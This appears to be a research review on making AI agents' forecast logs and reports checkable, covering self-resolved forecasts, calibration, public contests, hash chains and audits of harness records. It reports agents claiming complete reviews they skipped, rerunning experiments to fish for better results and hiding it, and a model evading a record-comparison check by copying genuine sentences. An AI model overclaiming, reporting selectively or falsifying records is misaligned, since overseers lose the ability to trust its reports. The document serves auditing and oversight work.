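*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* tests one remedy for false lessons, a system called WikiTrace. It links every lesson to a summary and the full record of the run it came from. The agent is prompted to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

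The researchers examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judged that in 52% of them the agent had gone wrong by following something in memory. On eight sets of tasks, agents with WikiTrace scored 90.2 on average, agents with the same lessons but no links scored 87.0, and agents without memory scored 79.5. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the lessons alone. It also failed 9.7% of the time when rerun without memory, so many individual failures reflect ordinary variation.

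Opening an old run changed an agent's plan 43% of the time. Following the links made each task 17% more expensive on average. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the instruction to use them. A link only makes checking possible. If the old run contains only the agent's own mistaken claim that it succeeded, following the link won't reveal the mistake. So each outcome in a forecast log should link to the register entry or delivery note that decided it.

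### How a lenient resolver distorts a forecast log

Suppose the agent itself resolves the twenty forecasts at 80%, of which twelve came true. It marks all twelve successes correctly, but counts four of the eight misses as successes because something arrived on time. The log then shows sixteen successes out of twenty, or 80%, and a Brier score of 0.16, the same figures as when five misses were left out. But every forecast is in the log, so matching orders against entries would not reveal the false successes.

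More generally, let $h$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the resolver accepts and $\ell$ the share of misses that it accepts. The recorded rate is

$$h_{\text{rec}} = s\,h + \ell\,(1-h)$$

The manager can estimate $s$ and $\ell$ by hand-checking a sample, then solve for $h$. In the example, this gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%. This corrects the overall rate, but she still won't know which entries are wrong. With a grader as lenient as the one in the BIRD experiment, the recorded rate would be 76% for an agent that was always wrong and 90% for one that was always right. Because that range is so narrow, a small sampling error would make the estimate of $h$ unreliable.

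Automated resolvers vary widely in how often and in which direction they err. In *REMem* (2026), a language model graded 100 answers to questions about long conversations and disagreed with human graders on seven. In five of those cases, it accepted a wrong answer. The resolver built by Bosse and colleagues showed no such bias, since its two wrong answers went in opposite directions, but it tended not to declare questions void. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o resolved 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for answers that people provided. In a study by Chainlink Labs, which develops data services for blockchains, accuracy on sports results was 99.7%.

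None of these systems resolved its own forecasts. An agent that resolves a question it forecast at 80% could favor the answer that makes its forecast look right, so a harness should at least hide the forecast from whichever model resolves the question.

### Retrieval that favours successes

Accurate grades can also mislead an agent if the harness uses them to choose which past forecasts to show it. Of the forty forecasts at 90%, 26 came true and 14 didn't. If the harness retrieves them by the formula above, at the same temperature, with a grade of 1 for each success and 0 for each miss, then misses make up 35% of these forecasts but only 14 / (14 + 26 × 7.39), or 6.8%, of what the agent sees. The agent would conclude that its 90% forecasts were slightly too cautious.

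This ranking makes sense when the agent wants an example to follow, though even then failures can be useful. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a task that required ten pieces of evidence. Without memory, the agent chose tools that covered 20% of what it needed. Memories of either successes or failures raised that to 80%, but the agent took five turns with successes and ten with failures. With both, it took five turns and made no failed tool calls. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that successes alone worked best when the memory held short records of past runs. When it held general principles, failures alone worked best for one of the models. The mix of memories that produces the best work won't generally match the mix of outcomes in the log.

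Ranking by similarity may also favour successes, because people and models often describe failures in different words. An entry for a punctual delivery mentions little besides Halden, bearings and a date. An entry for a late one may be mostly about a port strike, which makes it less similar to the question "Will Halden deliver the gaskets on time?" None of these studies measured this effect, and ranking could favour failures in some logs, so developers would have to test their own retrieval.

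Deleting entries can do more harm than ranking them badly. In one test of a memory with limited space, *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) found that all 319 failures happened because the memory had already dropped the entry the agent needed, not because another entry outranked it. A forecast log is small enough to keep whole, so the hit rate that the harness shows next to a lesson can cover every forecast, including those the agent doesn't retrieve.

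### When self-grading is harmless

Self-graded memory often works. *ReasoningBank* reports strong results using a language model to judge which runs succeeded, though it lists that model's errors as a limitation. Asadolahi and colleagues suggest that such systems do well where answers that look right usually are right. The risk is also small if nothing later depends on the grade. An agent that drafts three emails, grades them and sends the one it graded highest may choose badly, but the error won't affect later tasks.

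Forecasts have an advantage over database queries because the true outcome usually becomes known. If the criteria require the register to show at least 4,000 accepted units, the agent can read the number and grade its own forecast, and anyone can repeat the comparison. The agent needs an outside decision when the register is missing or ambiguous, for example if the warehouse accepted 4,000 units and sent 200 back the next day.

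## Live records: a company's forecasting agents and public contests

Since February 2026, seven forecasting agents have continuously predicted news events and looked up the results themselves. Vyborov and Dmytro Filatov built them on Trinity, Ability.ai's software for running agents. By July the log held 96,161 predictions, of which 73,552 had an outcome. The builders supplied all figures for the system. The agents forecast events that are still undecided and wait for the result, so no model can have learned the answer in training. Paleka and colleagues call this method the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster.

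### How the seven agents keep their log

Each agent covers one field: financial markets, AI and technology, geopolitics, energy, space and shipping, semiconductors, or biotech. Every four hours it writes 10 to 25 new predictions, and every two hours it searches the web for the outcomes of old ones. Each entry includes the statement, its probability, its time horizon and the agent's reasoning.

Two more agents work with the log. Cleon calculates the scores and sends each forecaster feedback on its calibration. When the probability and the outcome (0 or 1) differ by more than 0.40, Cleon passes the case to Cornelius, which records the failed assumption about the world as a lesson. One lesson is that OPEC+, a group of oil exporters, can change its output in less than the three months the forecast had assumed. Each agent searches the lessons from all seven before making a forecast, so this one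 could also help the agent that covers shipping.

The company's announcement, *New Research — A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026), calls these cases "confident misses", but the threshold also catches many forecasts that weren't confident. When an agent gives an event a 55% chance, the gap is 0.45 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't, so either result leads to a lesson. The request to Cornelius also presupposes that some assumption failed, much like the instruction given after failures in Nakayashiki's experiment, which misled several models. Many of the lessons may therefore give reasons for results that were just chance.

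The system also stores 56,347 "hidden-state hypotheses", which are assumptions about the present that forecasts relied on. Each has a win rate, calculated from the forecasts that used it. Hypotheses labelled "strong" win 75.0% of the time, "emerging" ones 68.2% and "fading" ones 59.0%. The system assigns these labels according to recent win rates, so some such pattern would appear even if the differences were luck, though Vyborov presents it as validation. A better test would be to fix the labels and count only later forecasts.

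The system handles failing hypotheses better than most agent memories do. One hypothesis, that US drug reviewers had found no new safety problem with a certain medicine, worked well for 117 forecasts before its score fell to 0.22. The system then issued an alert but kept the entry, so readers of the log can still see which hypothesis the agents used and when it stopped working.

The seven agents' combined Brier score is 0.194. On the same questions, always forecasting 50% would score 0.250 and a base-rate forecaster would score 0.217. The agents' skill score relative to the base-rate forecaster is 0.105. Vyborov calls that forecaster "oracle-advantaged", presumably because its rates come from the outcomes, which no forecaster could know beforehand. Five agents beat their own base rate, one tied and one did worse.

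These scores depend on the agents reading the outcomes correctly. Each agent interprets the web pages used to resolve its own forecasts, and it can presumably see what it predicted, although Vyborov stresses that all feedback comes from real events and that no model judges its own output. The builders post predictions and resolutions on a public dashboard, so an outsider could check a few hundred by hand.

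### The 22,609 forecasts without an outcome

The two totals differ by 22,609 forecasts, or 24% of the log. The totals alone don't show whether the deadlines for these forecasts are still to come or the agents failed to find out what happened.

All 22,609 forecasts could still be waiting to resolve. At the rates Vyborov gives, the seven agents write between 420 and 1,050 forecasts a day, so that is three to eight weeks of output. If a typical forecast takes that long to resolve, a backlog of this size is normal. Some take longer. A new part of the system looks for unexplained patterns in the news, proposes causes and requests forecasts to test them, and none of the first ten of these forecasts had a deadline before September.

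Forecasts awaiting an outcome can still distort the score for a while, as with Halden's delivery, which could resolve early only as a Yes. It would be more worrying if the agents had looked for an outcome and not found one. FutureSearch noticed that agents have trouble resolving questions that require proof that something did not happen. If that happened here, most of the missing outcomes would be No, and the score would leave out many of the wrong forecasts made by an agent that tends to expect too much to happen.

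The missing quarter is large enough to matter. If those forecasts average $m$, the score for the complete log is

$$\frac{73{,}552 \times 0.194 + 22{,}609\,m}{96{,}161} \approx 0.148 + 0.235\,m$$

At $m = 0.29$, the total is 0.217, the same as the base-rate forecaster's. This comparison is rough because the new outcomes would also change the baseline. A value of 0.29 is not extreme, since it is only slightly worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

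The builders could settle the question by giving every open entry a due date and one of three labels: not yet due, overdue or void. A reader would then need to check only the overdue and void entries. The same labels would show the purchasing agent's manager whether six blank outcomes are orders still in transit or deliveries that nobody looked up.

### What "93.5 to 99.7% noise" measures

Vyborov's main finding is that noise, defined as the same judge giving different answers to equivalent problems, makes up 93.5 to 99.7% of each agent's error. Bias, which means erring consistently in one direction, makes up at most 6.5%. Vyborov concludes that correcting probabilities can address only a few percent of the error.

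Whether this follows depends on how the builders calculated the noise, because yes-or-no outcomes vary even when a forecaster is perfectly consistent. Let $e_i = p_i - o_i$ be the error of forecast $i$ and $\bar e$ the average error in a group of similar forecasts. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias. The second includes both noise and the randomness of the outcomes. If the purchasing agent forecasts 80% for every order, its inconsistency is zero.

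| Orders that arrive on time | Brier score | Squared bias | Bias as a share of the score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.04 | 14% | 86% |

The agent in the second row is ten points overconfident and never changes its answer, but the remainder is still 95.5%, well within the range Vyborov reports. If the builders treated everything except the average error as noise, their result is weak evidence of inconsistency.

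Measuring inconsistency directly requires asking the same question several times. Vyborov cites a FutureSearch benchmark in which one model's forecast for a single question was below 20% in some runs and above 80% in others. This shows that inconsistency can be severe, but not that it causes nearly all of the error.

Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, gives numbers that allow an estimate for another system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. (This is not the Murphy who wrote about Finley.) It runs five times on each question and averages the answers. On one question, about whether a map website would start showing the "Gulf of America", the runs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*,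 define as

$$\text{BI} = 100\,\left(1 - \sqrt{B}\right)$$

where $B$ is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and always saying 50% scores 50. Using one run instead of five lowered the index from 77.1 to 75.3 on questions from prediction markets and from 58.6 to 58.0 on questions generated from databases. Converted back, averaging five runs reduced the Brier score by about 14% on the market questions and 3% on the others. Averaging five runs should remove most of the inconsistency, so in this system it was responsible for a modest part of the error. The seven agents may well be less consistent, but they would have to be very much less consistent to reach 93.5%.

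An August 2026 study by Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, with Philip Tetlock and Ville Satopää splits improvements in the Brier score into bias, noise and information. The information category is useful because knowing too little about a question is neither bias nor noise.

Cleon uses the split to decide what feedback to send. It advises an agent to shift its probabilities in general only if bias is a meaningful share of the agent's error. No agent currently meets that condition, so Cleon mostly sends advice on reasoning more consistently, with adjustments for particular kinds of question. But a share of the whole Brier score is the wrong standard, because much of that score comes from chance that nobody can remove. If an agent's stated confidence is 11 points off in every group of forecasts, its Brier score rises by 0.012. That is only 6% of a Brier score of 0.194,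 but about half of the 0.023 by which the seven agents beat the base rate.

### Advice that agents may not follow

Cleon began sending calibration feedback in March 2026. Vyborov compares five agents before and after the feedback began. Three improved on both the Brier score and the "surprise rate", with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Cleon repeatedly told the biotech agent that it was about 11 points underconfident. The agent raised its average confidence by 7.7 points, and its Brier score improved.

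The markets and semiconductor agents also received advice to raise their confidence, but they lowered it, and their surprise rates rose. Vyborov reports this and explains that the advice is only text in the prompt, which a model can ignore.

The biotech agent's surprise rate fell from 53.4% to 41.5%, but this is weaker evidence than the improvement in its Brier score. If "surprise" meant a confident prediction that failed, a rate of 53.4% would be worse than a coin toss, so the term probably means the same gap of more than 0.40 between forecast and outcome that triggers a lesson. By that definition, every forecast between 40% and 60% counts as a surprise whatever happens. The surprise rate therefore tends to fall automatically when an agent moves its forecasts out of this range by becoming more confident, and to rise when it becomes more cautious, a flaw the Brier score doesn't have.

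The comparison also has no control group. The questions and the news differed before and after March, so an agent could have improved because its field became easier to predict. The builders could test the advice by withholding it for a random half of new forecasts.

### Correcting the numbers directly

The harness can avoid the problem of ignored advice by changing the probability itself. A common method is Platt scaling, or Platt calibration, which works with the logarithm of the odds. If the agent states $p$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

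$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The software fits $a$ and $b$ to past forecasts and their outcomes. A value of $a$ below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them away from it. A negative $b$ lowers every forecast.

The purchasing agent's record, for example, has ten forecasts at 80%, of which six came true, and ten at 40%, of which two did. The values that fit are $a = 1$ and $b = -0.98$, which multiplies the odds by 3/8. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4:1, which become 1.5:1, or 60%. A forecast of 40% becomes 20%. If the agent gives a forecast of 90% for a new order, the harness changes it to 77%.

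A correction always looks good on the forecasts used to fit it, and twenty forecasts are far too few to fit a reliable correction. Murphy's system fits the correction for each question using only the other questions.

A single correction for everything can also do damage. Suppose an agent is overconfident about politics but forecasts rare events well, giving them about 3%. Fitted on both together, $a$ might come out at 0.5. That sensibly turns a 90% forecast about politics into 75%, but it also turns the accurate 3% into 15%. Murphy therefore adds a term for each source of questions:

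$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s$$

For the source with the rare events, a $\delta_s$ of about −1.7 (with $b = 0$) lowers a 15% forecast to 3%. The fitting procedure penalises large values of $\delta_s$, so the correction for a source with few past forecasts stays close to the common one. A purchasing agent could use one such term for deliveries and another for steel prices.

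The gains from this correction depend on how badly calibrated the forecaster was. For the full Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, Murphy found almost no effect. A simpler version without search did much worse on database questions when given general base rates, falling from 59.8 to 51.9 on the Brier Index. The per-source correction recovered 5.0 points. An ICML abstract with the same title as Murphy's paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that calibration did contribute in tests with five underlying models.

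*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, cites a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 old Metaculus questions without Platt scaling and 0.0934 with it. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the system did slightly worse than the crowd without the correction and slightly better with it. The review cautions against treating tests on old questions as proof that bots match the best people.

An agent can't learn from Platt scaling that OPEC+ acts quickly, and as long as $a$ is positive, the scaling never changes which of two forecasts from the same source is higher. Written feedback can in principle improve the reasoning as well as the probability. Using both at once can overcorrect if the harness doesn't track how much the agent has already corrected itself. The biotech agent was 11 points underconfident and corrected 7.7 of them itself. If the harness had kept adding the full 11 points,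 the final forecasts would have been 7.7 points overconfident. The log should therefore contain both the agent's own probability and the corrected one, and the software should refit the correction after any change in the feedback.

### Contests where the organiser keeps the record

Metaculus and ForecastBench run contests on open questions in which the forecasters have no control over the record.

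In the Metaculus contest for AI bots in spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus launches and resolves the questions, and it ranks bots mainly by the forecast that stands at one set moment. An unanswered question counts as zero, as in other Metaculus tournaments. FutureSearch's bot had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

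The organisers prefer total scores to averages because of what happened when Metaculus ranked people on its main site by average score. The leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. Metaculus then required at least 30 answers, and the new leaders had all answered between 30 and 40.

A team of ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus compared this team with a team of ten bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions. Choosing them by their results on those 99 would have favored bots that had been lucky.

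Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) designed the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench to include only questions with no known answer when forecasters submit. The institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* describes a new round of 500 questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and half from databases of things like share prices. Entrants can download the questions at midnight UTC on the due date and must upload their answers to a folder the institute provides. Software collects new questions and outcomes every night, according to Epoch AI.

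An entry must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the ForecastBench leaderboard, and the organisers fill any gaps with a forecast of 50%. Filling gaps this way is safe here because entrants must decide what to leave out before anyone knows the outcomes, but it would be too lenient for an agent that had lost its worst forecasts.

### How AI entrants stood in late 2026

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the bot team on Metaculus by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the margin fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer contest. These last two margins are small enough that they could easily be chance. The best people still have an edge individually, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, though that was down from nine one season earlier.

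Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer edition and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the contest, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

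By July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from Cassi AI. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the comparison. It had already pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also cited the large lead of the Metaculus professionals, which has since almost disappeared.

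*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outsider's examination of the dispute, used the public data to recalculate scores from 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The due-date price is a demanding standard because the price in the question file was ten days older. Submitting the older price unchanged would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. Only about a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard scored higher, including the superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6.

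Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published index had fallen from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no forecasts since 2024. The scale depends on the difficulty of all market questions so far, and the later questions were harder. Anyone who had saved only the published scores would have seen what looked like a decline in skill. Dominus could find the cause because the original probabilities and outcomes were still available.

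### What a self-kept record lacks

The seven agents' log holds far more resolved forecasts than any single bot could make in a Metaculus season, but the contests' records have protections that the log lacks.

| | Seven agents | Metaculus bot contest | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Mostly the agents | Metaculus | The organisers' software |
| When forecasts count | Whenever an agent makes one | At a set time for each question | On a due date every two weeks |
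| Who decides the outcome | The agent that made the forecast | Metaculus | The organisers, from markets and databases |
| A question without a forecast | Leaves no trace | Adds 0 points | Counts as a 50% forecast |

Good baselines partly make up for this. Vyborov and Filatov compare their agents with base rates on the same questions, which guards against mistaking a good score for skill when one answer is much more common than the other. The comparison doesn't show whether another forecaster would have done better. Vyborov lists published Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and roughly 0.12 to 0.21 for other AI systems, but warns that they come from different questions. On half of ForecastBench's questions, every entrant can be compared with the market price, which is a strong baseline.

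If a prediction appears on the public dashboard before the event, an outsider can save a copy and notice any later change. But the dashboard doesn't show when an agent considered a question and published no prediction, whereas a contest organiser has the full list of questions. An organiser's record can also contain unresolved questions. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later, but ForecastBench's published files show which ones.

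A company can enter its delivery-forecasting agent in a public contest, though not the deliveries themselves, and compare the results with its own records. Vyborov and Filatov could do the same with their seven agents on ForecastBench, where a system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. If the skill score there were far below the one in their own log, they would have reason to check how the agents choose and resolve their questions.

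## OverclaimBench and Hearsay: checking an agent's account against a second record

Contest organisers wrote the list of questions, so they can see which ones a bot skipped. Someone who delegates work to an agent often has only its final report, and the agent may not mention that it skipped part of the work.

### Reviews that agents didn't finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents overclaim. In its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent gets a folder of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fit in the model's context and all the tools work, so the agent can read everything. The agent is also prompted to report what its review covered.

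The researchers compared each report with the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent or one of its helper agents. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs with twelve models, and 80.4% of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading. Some claimed a complete review, and others didn't mention the unread files.

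| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read something from every file, mostly because of the text they hadn't read. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were hard to find, but their readers knew that someone should check the work again.

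Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models from the same company were no more honest. Requiring agents to use helpers increased the number of files read, but when reviews were still incomplete, 83 to 100% of the reports hid this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. They designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary work.

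A forecast log can contain the same kind of claim. The purchasing agent may write that it checked the carrier's tracking page, the port notices and all of Halden's emails before it settled on 80%. The harness can instead fill in the list of sources checked from the tool calls. If the manager asks in April whether the agent logged all its March forecasts, the agent's "yes" is weak evidence that it did.

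### Trying many times and reporting the best

A report can also mislead by leaving out failed attempts. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a model, and compared the results with a recent human method that the agents hadn't seen. Neither agent came close to matching it. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own write-up.

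An agent can produce an impressive forecasting record by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. Suppose the purchasing agent tests ten prompts, each on its own batch of forty old orders. With every prompt, it gives each order an 80% chance of arriving on time. In the long run 80% do, so each prompt's true Brier score is 0.16. An average batch has eight late deliveries, but the luckiest of ten will typically have about four, which improves the score to 0.10. If the agent reports only that batch, all forty entries are genuine, but the manager doesn't find out about the other 360.

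Agents also act on their own optimistic reading of past results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyses records of existing agent runs, including some where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. When these agents judged an experiment to be an improvement, it had beaten the best result so far only 16% of the time, but they built on it in later experiments 91% of the time. In a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%. The agents' verdicts mattered less there, since they also built on 60% of the experiments they had judged not to be improvements.

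Other reports contain real numbers attached to the wrong experiment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 papers written by research agents had passed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from the wrong run, measure or experiment. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of these. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake by reporting a good Brier score from its steel price forecasts as its score for deliveries. Each reported score should therefore link to the forecasts it covers.

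Agents don't always report selectively in their own favour. A review of the model calls and code from two research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative.

An agent can also select among results without stating anything false. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents with different personas analyse the same data, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions by defensible methods. They propose having agents run and log many plausible analyses, so that readers can see how unusual the reported one is. They applied this to an earlier study in which 42 human teams had analysed the same immigration data, and found that 13.5% of the teams' reported analyses fell in the most extreme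 5% of the plausible range.

An agent can do the same with a forecast by estimating the chance of an on-time delivery five times, getting answers between 60% and 90%, and submitting the one that makes a backup order unnecessary. The harness should log all five estimates and the rule that determines which one counts.

### A log with three entries

Readers can recalculate a score from a forecast log, but the result is only as good as the entries. Hash chains protect the entries' integrity. The fingerprints come from a function $H$, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a second text with the same one. The fingerprint of entry $i$ also depends on the one before it:

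$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

The purchasing agent's first three entries in March might look like this, with invented fingerprints of four characters:

| No. | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 09:40: Halden delivers the bearings by 20 March, 80% | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 5 March, 14:10: the steel price stays below the limit, 70% | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 12 March, 11:25: Halden delivers the bearings by 20 March, 35% | 7c09 | e2d6 |

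Suppose the bearings come late and somebody changes the first entry from 80% to 35%. The entry's fingerprint is no longer a41f, so it doesn't match the copy in entry 2. But anyone who can write to the log can also recalculate all three fingerprints in a fraction of a second, which makes the chain valid again.

The manager can catch this if she has an email from 12 March that contains "e2d6", because the recalculated chain ends in a different fingerprint. Giving somebody a fingerprint in this way is called a commitment. It fixes the contents of the log up to that point without revealing them.

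| What somebody does to the log | Chain alone | Chain and a fingerprint held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 1 and nothing else | Detects it | Detects it |
| Changes entry 1 and recalculates the chain | Misses it | Detects it |
| Deletes entry 3 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Shows the manager and the auditor different versions | Misses it | Detects it, if both check the same fingerprint |
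| Writes 35% on 2 March when the model had said 80% | Misses it | Misses it |
| Never enters the steel forecast | Misses it | Misses it |

The tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* fit this table. The researchers edited one entry in a 10,000-entry log and repeated the test at ten different positions. The chain detected nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry contains that entry's fingerprint. The chain also never detected when the log was split into two versions, since each version was valid by itself. Comparing the versions with fingerprints published on a blockchain revealed every split.

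A timestamp adds a date that the company can't choose. An outside authority receives the entry's fingerprint, adds the current time and signs both. This shows that the entry existed by then, so nobody can write a forecast on 21 March and pass it off as one from 2 March.

A timestamp doesn't show that the forecast was the only one. An agent could get separate timestamps for forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%, wait for the delivery and show the manager only the most accurate one. A numbered chain prevents this if the manager insists on seeing every entry up to the one whose fingerprint she holds.

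The harness should also commit to each forecast before anyone could know the outcome. If it sends a fingerprint to the manager every midnight, somebody can still rewrite that morning's forecasts in the afternoon. This does no harm if the delivery is due in 18 days, but if it was due at noon, they could change the forecast to match what happened.

A signature shows which key sealed a log, but it doesn't make the contents true. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that signs and timestamps records of entire agent runs, and warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check would detect. The system captured every expected model call and every expected call to one common type of tool, but only about 65% of the types of evidence that the test scenarios were supposed to produce, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

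### What readers notice in a false record

Records can be wrong even when nobody tampers with them. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public rankings of agents and found archived records that listed the grading program's actions as the agent's own. In another case, about half of one agent's conversations ended without triggering grading, and the software stored them as failures. This error accounted for a 13-point gap between that agent and a more specialised one. Liu recommends labelling every recorded action with its source and reporting what share of the runs were graded.

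Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Hearsay* whether someone who wasn't present can check a harness's record. They first used a language model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept a log that only the framework itself wrote. Seyedkazemi Ardebili similarly examined the documentation of eleven tools for recording agent runs and found no protection against undetected changes to the records.

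Next, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The chain verified for all 28 records, because nobody changed them after aider wrote them.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, can lose information even when nobody tampers with its records. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and all 19 looked complete.

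The researchers then tested whether careful readers could spot false records. They changed one detail in each of 115 records by removing a message, rewriting one or inventing one. The changes were subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side did no better than chance at picking out the altered one. Three models and a group of human annotators each saw one version at a time.

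| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones. But if 10 of 100 records were altered, it would find about five of them and wrongly flag four or five others. Gemini found more of the altered records mainly because it flagged so many records overall.

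Missing replies were even harder to spot. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet doubted 5 of 13 honest ones and 7 of the 14 with a reply left out. It recognised all 14 invented sentences when asked that question, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own words every time. A manager who asks a model to summarise a forecast log could therefore get a summary that repeats false entries without warning.

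### Comparing two records

A harness has to call the model and act on files or other programs, so software outside it can record those calls and actions. Dai and colleagues had their test environment log every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed, in a log the harness could not write to. Their software then compared this log with the harness's own record. The harness had left out any message that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or changed any message that appeared only in its own record.

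In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and didn't wrongly flag any of the 84 clean records. It also reported missing messages in 15 of those 84, which were real gaps left by SWE-agent.

Harnesses legitimately write some text themselves, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions. In an earlier test, with the exceptions chosen beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records, most of them because the last tool output in a run never goes back to the model. After the researchers extended the list, it flagged one.

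They also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false messages that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. Copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked in all 35 attempts, because the comparison checked only that the model had written that sentence at some point. A stricter version that let each genuine message match only once stopped the copying, but it flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. In a forecast log, someone could copy "80%, on time" from the bearings order to the gaskets order, so each forecast needs an order number.

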